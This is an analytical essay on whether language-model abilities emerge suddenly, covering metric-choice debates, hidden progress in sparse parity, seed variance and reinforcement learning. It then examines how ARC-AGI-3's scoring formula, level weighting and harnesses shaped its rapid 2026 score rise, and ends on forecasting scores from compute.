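Their evidence from BIG-bench is broader but less direct. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics ever produced a jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the correct option is the most probable. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks use those two metrics, since it would be unremarkable if 90% did.

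They also took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and replaced the grade with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score squares the difference between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares, so lower is better.

Finally, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. Larger networks reconstructed photographs with steadily smaller errors, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but their scores jumped when they had to get several right in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.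 The researchers say they don't rule out real emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. They looked at six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped. In all six, the loss on the correct answers had been improving while the score stayed flat. On three of these tasks, which required written answers, the loss curve also bent at the point where the score jumped. They then rescored three written-answer tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, and the scores still jumped at the same point. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

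A metric that gives partial credit can still jump. BLEU compares sequences of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates. If one rate is zero, the score is zero, so even a perfect three-word answer can score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, both BLEU and one version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. Jumps under these metrics are therefore weaker evidence of sudden abilities than they first appear.

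The kinds of tasks that jumped are more of a problem for the idea that long chains of steps explain every jump. Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and found that a relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent. If jumps happened mainly because the chances of getting each step right multiply, those subjects should have had some of the highest shares. The multiple-choice grade could still account for many of the other jumps, since it has a threshold even when the answer is a single token.

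In 2023, Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. One of his arguments was that people care about exact answers. For 15 + 23 they want 38, and it is unclear why 37 should earn more credit than −2.591, or how much more. This is a good reason to keep measuring accuracy, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model, which was the point in dispute.

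Wei also argued that a smooth substitute metric matters mainly if it can predict the exact score, and had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Since then, PassUntil and the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues have made such predictions in some cases, though only over limited ranges of scale. Wei further argued that smooth improvement on some tasks doesn't imply smooth improvement on all. For example, when LaMDA models converted phonetic spelling into ordinary English, even their loss had a large kink that was hard to predict.

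Wei's hardest example for the critics is a score that falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. In the formula p^L, the score always rises with p, the chance of getting each token right, so steady progress per token can't produce a decline, whatever the answer's length L. Something else has to change, such as how much probability larger models give to a plausible wrong answer.

### Thresholds in training loss

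In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested versions saved during training. Another 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

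Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 datasets, regardless of model size. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese.

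To find out whether accuracy had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both showed the same turning point. The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but the models were not necessarily learning the answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options. If it picks one at random and gives it 100%, its average Brier score is 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, even though it has learned nothing about the answer.

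Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger models gave less extreme probabilities on multiple-choice tasks. This weakens the result for LaMDA, because part of the smooth improvement in its Brier score may have come from the models becoming less overconfident rather than getting closer to the right answers.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) draws a similar lesson from Du's work, arguing that whether a metric is continuous matters less than how its values compare with a meaningful baseline, such as guessing. A continuous metric can still stay at 25% for most of training.

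Du's results are nevertheless evidence of a bend in the curve rather than a jump, since scores climbed gradually below the threshold. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, split into the same tokens. The team reported the continuous metrics for the two exam collections, where guessing earns 25%, but not for the mathematics problems, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

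### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Even if a model's loss on the correct answer falls smoothly, its multiple-choice score may not improve smoothly, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 40%. The model gets the question right if three wrong options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%.

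Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the results tracked training compute. They illustrate the method with ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles:

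1. They took the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On about 90% of questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75.
2. They divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the available options. Only about 40% of questions still had such a high correlation.
3. They converted these shares into right or wrong answers, which weakened the correlations further.

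Most of the damage in this example came in the second step, before any all-or-nothing scoring. A model can become much more likely to write the correct answer and still start getting the question wrong. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.1% and each of three wrong options 0.05%, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. It gets the question right because the correct option is the most likely of the four. A larger model that has learned to answer with one of the options might give the correct one 10% and a wrong one 20%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it is a hundred times more likely to write the correct answer.

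These shifts don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct option, so the effect depends on the question. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy didn't restore the lost correlation either, which qualifies the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option separately. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but that for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

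### Progress that neither score nor loss can show

In some cases, no measure of a model's answers shows that it is about to succeed. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a problem called sparse parity. A network is given random strings of n values, each +1 or −1, and has to determine whether the number of −1s in k particular positions is even or odd, without being told which positions count. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a network that has identified two of the three correct positions still does no better than guessing.

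Many kinds of network learned to solve small versions of the problem perfectly. In almost all of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. Two results suggest that training does not simply try out solutions at random until it finds the right one. A random search would have its highest chance of success at the start, so a few lucky runs would finish very early, but none did in a million trials. The time a network needed also depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on the random examples it saw.

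Their mathematical analysis suggests steady progress instead. At each training step, the average correction to the weights is slightly different for the positions that affect the answer than for the others, so those positions gradually gain influence. They proved that an idealised network's error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network finds the solution.

The sparse parity result goes beyond the argument about metrics. In the GPT-3 arithmetic tests, a different measure of the same outputs showed gradual improvement, but in sparse parity the loss is as flat as the accuracy, and the progress is visible only in the weights. Two types of wide network with an unusual kind of artificial neuron had no plateau, though, and their error fell steadily from the start. The sparse parity results concern training time on an artificial problem, so they don't show how often larger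 language models improve in the same hidden way.

### Training runs that split into successes and failures

Most comparisons of model sizes use one training run per size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training many times with different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, the team trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

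At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. Some seeds gave a smooth curve from size to size, while others gave a sudden jump. The most common result also jumped at a certain size, but the average over all seeds rose more gradually. The share of networks that got more than 20% of the sums right also rose more gradually, apart from a sharp change between two and three layers.

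Training only one model of each size can make a steady rise in the average score look like a sudden jump. Suppose a training run either fails completely or succeeds, and its chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises in equal steps, but someone who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The size at which the jump appears would depend on luck and might change if the experiment were repeated.

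The team still found two groups when it replaced exact accuracy with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of an answer. The probability of learning the general method may change smoothly, but a particular network either learns it or doesn't.

Random splits can also explain some scores that fall before they rise. On a counting task, the average score fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Wei's examples of falling scores came from published models, so they could have the same cause, but nobody can tell without repeating the training.

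Repeating the experiment with a large language model would cost too much, so the team used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most models scored near 0% because they didn't give a valid answer. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every model got at least close to that level. A version with three times as many parameters already did so at 10%.

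The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, although the general training loss did not, so it is unlikely that accuracy alone created the two groups. However, these jumps mostly reflect whether a model has learned to answer in the required format. That probably doesn't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice questions with examples in the prompt. Du's team suspects that the difference is due to how hard the questions are.

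Another of Zhao's experiments tested whether networks that turn statements into questions use sentence structure or just word order. Most three-layer networks applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Six-layer networks were more consistent, and most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

Some abilities do require a network of a minimum size. In the addition experiment, no single-layer network handled the longer sums, however wide it was. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, and presents this as a very strong argument against the mirage view. But harder versions of the task need more layers, so scores on a benchmark that mixed many difficulties could still rise gradually.

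### Models trained with rewards

Most of this evidence comes from models that learned by predicting text. Newer reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and are rewarded for good results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes a shift in such models from carrying out procedures to planning strategies. It attributes this shift to more reinforcement learning, rewards for exploration, and search while the model is answering, but leaves open whether the models learn to plan this way suddenly or gradually.

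Reinforcement learning also complicates Du's proposal to define emergence by pretraining loss. Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this later training. A threshold in pretraining loss therefore can't predict when reinforcement learning will produce a new ability.

There is also a simple reason to expect real acceleration here. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average reward is p. If training adjusts the model's log-odds of success in proportion to how much this raises the average reward, the log-odds rise at a speed proportional to

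p(1 − p)

When a model's success rate is 0.1%, it learns 250 times more slowly than at 50%, because it rarely has a success to learn from. Going from 0.1% to 90%, it would spend 88% of its training time getting to 1%, another 9% getting to 10%, and less than 3% on the rest.

In this toy model, progress accelerates even on the log-odds scale, so the jump doesn't come from a nonlinear score. In real training, developers can avoid much of the long wait by starting with easier problems, rewarding partial solutions, or rescaling rewards so that rare successes count for more. The model can also learn the skill from other problems that it already solves fairly often.

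### Sharp, unpredictable, or abrupt inside the model

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The dispute has lasted partly because it combines three claims: that the curve is sharp, that nobody could have predicted it, and that the mechanism inside the model changes abruptly. Wei's definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged sharpness and unpredictability together. The main cases give different answers to the three claims:

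| Case | Sharp curve? | Predictable? | Abrupt inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | With accuracy, but not with edit distance | Roughly, from the success rate per token | Unknown |
| MMLU and C-Eval as loss falls | A bend, with accuracy and both continuous metrics | Not from scores above the threshold | Unknown |
| Sparse parity | Yes, in both accuracy and loss | For small problems, from their size | No |
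| Addition with longer numbers | In some single runs, but less so on average | The share of successes, but not a single run | Partly, since there is a minimum size |

A curve can be sharp and still be predictable, or hard to predict without being sharp. For small parity problems, the number of training steps before the jump grows regularly with n and k, so one can estimate when it will come while the error is still at 50%. A curve with no jump can be hard to predict when probability drifts back and forth between the wrong options of a multiple-choice question.

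The shape of a curve is an even poorer guide to the mechanism. A smooth average can hide many skills that each appear abruptly, as in Zhilin Zhao's model of learning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point, and presents this as evidence of a real reorganisation. Simultaneous changes make it less likely that one badly chosen metric is responsible. But word length and vocabulary describe a model's output, which can change suddenly while the weights change gradually, as happened in sparse parity. To establish an abrupt change in the mechanism, researchers would have to track the parts of the network that produce the ability.

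## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 99.9% within six months

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. ARC Prize has published the scoring rules, much of its human data and recordings of failed attempts, so readers can check how much of the rise comes from the scoring formula. The formula squares a ratio, which can make steady progress look like a jump, but squaring accounts for little of the rise. The order and weighting of the levels matter more, and the last 37 points came with a different harness. Progress was still very fast after allowing for these factors.

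### The games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal.

Each game has at least six levels, and players must complete each level to reach the next. The first is deliberately easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Random play rarely succeeds after the first level. The designers limited it to one success in 10,000 tries, although they tolerated lucky wins on opening levels. In the game ls20, random play beats the first level about once in 355 tries.

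The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games for official scores and keeps another 55 for its competition.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what the foundation means when it calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans. But the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end.

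### Scoring one game

For each completed level, the formula compares the number of actions the AI system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level the first time they played the game. If the number of people is even, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values. Restarting a level counts as an action, but thinking does not, no matter how long it takes or how much it costs.

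Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, with zero for unfinished levels, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. To save money, ARC Prize also ends a run once the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A made-up game with six levels shows how the rules work together:

| Level and weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Score × weight |
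|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | 250, without success | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | – | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the game score is 4.15/21, or 19.8%. The system completed levels worth 10/21 of the total, so it could not have scored more than 47.6% however efficiently it played. As *Witness* (2026) explains for another set of puzzle games scored with the same formula, beating the human baseline on one level can make up for slow play on another, but not for an unsolved level.

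The level formula printed in the benchmark's technical report is different. It caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%, although the report's text gives the maximum as 115%. The official documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio first and then caps the result at 1.15. *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describe the official scoring software the same way, so the printed equation is probably a mistake. The discrepancy doesn't affect levels where the system is slower than the human baseline, and those levels matter most for low scores.

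The weights matter much more. On the public games, a system that completed only the first level of each game, at human efficiency, would solve 14% of all levels but score 3.5%. Completing the first two levels of every game would raise the score to 10.6%.

### The rule change in April

At launch, the second-best human player set the baseline, and the maximum score on a level was 100%. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum to 115%. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice had made the minimum number of actions unreachable, so a tight baseline partly measured luck. Under the old maximum, someone who fell short of the baseline on one level couldn't score 100% overall, even after beating it easily on every other level.

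The launch scores come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the revised ones from the April version of the technical report:

| Model | Launch score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first. GPT-5.4's score fell. The new rules alone can't have caused the drop, because a more lenient baseline and a higher maximum can only raise a run's score. Something else must have changed, such as the runs or the games. On the same day, ARC Prize released new versions of fifteen public games.

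Neither ranking is strong evidence that one model is better than another. If the semi-private games have about seven levels each, as the public ones do, completing the first level of one more game at human efficiency adds 0.065 points to the total. Gemini's lead over Opus 4.6 at launch was equal to about two such levels. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so a little luck could have reversed the order.

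### The rise on two scales

The best official scores then rose as follows. All are for the semi-private games.

| Date (2026) | Model and reasoning effort | Harness | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, max | Standard, original prompt | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard, new prompt | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Standard | 7.8% | −2.5 |
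| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high | Standard | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, max | Standard | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, high | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models and lets a model pass notes to itself from turn to turn. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models.

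ARC Prize changed the prompt because GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, which left them without notes for later turns. The new prompt states explicitly that a model's reply will carry forward (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. Some of the lowest scores may therefore partly reflect an unclear instruction.

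Within the Standard harness, the log-odds of the score rose by 1.1, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4 units from one row to the next, and no single model stands out. In percentage points, the same gains were 1, 6, 22 and 33, which look like a sudden acceleration. The total gain of 5.8 units is still remarkable for less than six months. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models took nine months to gain 5.2 units, going from 3.0% to 84.6%. This comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3's score is not a success rate.

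The final step is by far the largest, at 6.4 units, but much of that comes from tiny score differences near 100%. At its "max" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, 3.7 units above its score in the Standard harness at the same setting. That gap is still more than twice any of the earlier gains, but it is a difference between two harnesses running the same model.

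Later scores cover much of the range between 0% and 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which does not label the harness, lists scores from September and October of 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 10.1% for Grok 4.7, 35.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97%. But Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17%, despite scoring 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

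### How much squaring explains

Without the cut-off, squaring could explain the whole rise. A system that finished every level but needed 14 times as many actions as a person would score 0.5%. If it then became steadily more efficient, its score would rise sharply even though it completed no more levels.

The cut-off rules this out. A system that completes a level has used at most five times the human number of actions, so its efficiency ratio is at least 0.2 and its level score is at least 4%. Using the ratio without squaring it can therefore multiply a score by at most 5, and giving full credit for every completed level can multiply it by at most 25. A total of 0.5% could have been at most 2.5% under linear scoring and at most 12.5% if only completion counted.

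In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so that share was at least 62.7%. In the March run it was at most 12.5%, even if the run used the maximum number of actions on every level it completed, so the share rose at least fivefold.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% officially. Recordings show that in the public game ka59, it completed only the first of seven levels, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04%. This implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for that level. Linear scoring would have given it 2.7%, and scoring based only on completion would have given it 3.6%.

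In the game ar25, Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to complete the first of eight levels, against an implied baseline of about 32. It scored 0.15% for the game, but would have scored 0.7% under linear scoring and 2.8% if only completion counted. Squaring cut the score by a factor of about four, but the score would have been low under any of the three formulas because Opus 4.7 never completed the second level.

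ARC Prize found that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people, which it calls a "binary-like pattern." It had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could complete the games. In the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its "max" setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, four of them at or above human level.

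An agent called SARBLOH, which writes programs to search for solutions, gives similar evidence at an intermediate score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a run in which it completed 143 of the 183 public levels and scored 59.4%. On the levels it completed, it typically used 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline. It earned the maximum of 115% on 62% of those levels, so squaring can't have lowered its score there.

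### The effect of having to play in order

Completing a level is itself an all-or-nothing result, and the order of the levels adds another nonlinearity. Suppose a game has seven levels and a system completes each one it reaches with the same probability q. It earns the weight of level k only if it completes the first k levels, which happens with probability q^k. If every completed level earns 100%, the average game score is

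(q + 2q² + 3q³ + … + 7q⁷) / 28

Solving this for q gives the chance of completing a level that would produce each of the official scores:

| Score in the Standard harness | Implied chance per level |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 24% |
| 7.8% | 52% |
| 30.2% | 77% |
| 62.7% | 91% |

On this view, there is hardly a jump. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, could already complete about half the levels it reached. Claude Opus 5 improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by less than GPT-5.6 Sol had improved on Opus 4.8, yet Opus 5 raised the official score by more than 22 points and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by only 6.

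Early levels in real games are easier than later ones, so models probably did better on the early levels than the table suggests and worse on the later ones. The calculation therefore doesn't measure any model's actual success rate. But it shows that the order and weighting of levels can hide a good deal of progress at the bottom of the scale, even if no completed level loses points for inefficiency. They don't explain the whole jump, because going from 11% to 91% per level in less than six months is still a large change.

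### Objections to the formula

The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce the result they wanted. Squaring penalises systems that are slower than people, the weights favour the hardest levels, and the upper limits hide superhuman play. As a result, momom2 argues, the score is most informative when a system approaches human performance.

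The 100% human score reflects only whether people could complete the games, while the AI scores measure how efficiently a single system played. OpenAI estimates from the public recordings that the average human tester would score 48% under the AI formula, and momom2 estimates 40% to 80% from the published graphs. The launch models were far below both estimates, but comparing 0.5% with 100% exaggerates the gap.

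The designers wanted to measure how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game, so they penalised it for trying moves at random until something worked. They considered linear scoring too generous because a system that used twice as many actions as a person would still get 50%. They scored each level separately because a long level would otherwise outweigh the short ones, and they gave early levels little weight because a system might solve them by luck.

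These rules are sensible for deciding whether a system has matched people, but they make it harder to compare systems that are far from doing so. A tutorial level adds very little to the score, whether the system solved it by careful reasoning or by luck. Publishing the number of completed levels next to the official score would have shown much of the progress that the score left out, without extra testing.

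The formula also loses information near the top, because a system gets the maximum score for a level by using only 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, and further gains in efficiency don't raise it. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent that completed 17 more levels than another while using 25% fewer actions, and notes that the official score only partly reflects this difference. It therefore reports levels and actions separately and compares the agent with recordings of individual people.

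### What the failed runs contained

While the best official scores were still below 1%, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For each public game, it wrote down the correct strategy and had AI coding agents compare the model's reasoning with that strategy. People then checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common ways the models failed.

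The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 had encountered both the rotation and the dipping by its sixth action, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as Breakout and used its actions to test rules that didn't apply.

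The last problem was that a model could complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 treated a click as teleporting its character. This was wrong but happened to work on the first level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept applying the same theory and never recovered. Even its partial score therefore overstated how well it understood the game.

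The two models also had different weaknesses, which their scores could not show. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but rarely committed to any. Part of this contrast may come from the test conditions. GPT-5.5's official runs did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize studied separate runs in which the model was asked to explain its thinking.

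Recordings of the next model, Opus 4.8, showed progress that the official score barely reflected. It worked out the mirror rule in ar25 almost at once and completed the first level in 24 actions, compared with 136 for Opus 4.7. In dc22, it completed three levels, while Opus 4.7 had spent 295 actions without learning which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 then wasted about 490 actions on the fourth level, going through five theories that contradicted each other.

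Such recordings contain more information than a score, but interpreting them takes judgement. ARC Prize first wrote that Opus 4.7 had correctly understood the mirrored movement in ar25 by its fourth action. Later, when comparing the model with Opus 4.8, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 had solved the level by brute force and had never put the rule into words. The recordings helped identify models' mistakes but gave no indication of how soon a model would stop making them.

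### Memory and the harness

Some of the models' difficulties came from the harness. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. On each turn, the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and a few brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too.

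OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. This raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced the tokens it wrote to about a sixth. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI changed both settings at once in its headline comparison, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

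OpenAI measured the 38.3% on the public games, but some reports compared it with Opus 5's official score of 30.2% and put OpenAI's model ahead. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Opus 4.8 also did better on the public games, with 4.9% against 1.5%. ARC Prize designed the public games to be easier, although its current testing policy describes them as harder.

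At launch, ARC Prize had ruled out special harnesses for official scores because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software around it. Its co-founder François Chollet argued that if ordinary people can handle a new task without special help, a general intelligence should too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet clarified the rule after OpenAI's experiment. Software made for the benchmark was still not allowed, but testers could use general settings available to every customer if they reported those settings and the cost. Chollet acknowledged that this might make comparisons between companies less even.

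This distinction seems reasonable. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so deleting a model's reasoning after each move creates a handicap that the human testers didn't have. A program full of hints about ARC puzzles is different because it helps the model with the puzzles themselves.

ARC Prize's main evidence against custom harnesses came from tests before the launch. It had hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, and it tested these harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the games well enough, but that strategies built for familiar games don't carry over to new ones.

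The first conclusion follows from the result. The second is less convincing because the harness carried over to tr87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on. It did fail on another game. The 97.1% also shows that a score of zero can mean very little.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max":

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
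|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. Even at "none", the model scored 34 points higher than at "max" in the Standard harness. Good memory apparently replaced much of the thinking the model otherwise had to repeat every turn. On games it solved in both harnesses at the same setting, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

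The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many news reports compare, come from different harnesses. A fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the newer model scored 62.7%. The closest available comparison with retained memory is 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.6% for the newer model, although the 38.3% comes from the public games and OpenAI's own software. The newer model did much better under both conditions, so the article's title overstates the harness's effect.

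### Practice with the format

Models released after March 2026 may also have been trained on games similar to those in the benchmark. The technical report warned that developers could train a model on large numbers of such games, which would raise its score without making it better at anything else. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained the model's sudden improvement.

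Results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some support to this suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

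Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that a poor result on one unusual game could reflect an isolated weakness. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less. Both observations are consistent with Opus 5 having become generally better at unfamiliar games and also having had practice with this kind. Separating the two effects would require detailed results from several new sets of games whose format no developer had seen.

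## Forecasting benchmark scores from data

When the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%, forecasters had almost nothing to extrapolate. To predict when such a score will rise, they need another quantity that is already changing. Researchers have tried training compute, scores on older benchmarks, the length of tasks models can complete, and the history of earlier benchmarks.

### From compute to loss to score

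OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's coding performance before it had finished training the model. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it extrapolated from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. The method has five steps:

1. Train several small models and have each one attempt every problem many times.
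2. Calculate each problem's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.
3. Take the logarithm of each pass rate and average the results over all problems. This is the mean log pass rate.
4. Fit the power law −(mean log pass rate) = α·C^(−k), where C is training compute and α and k are constants.
5. Insert the large model's compute.

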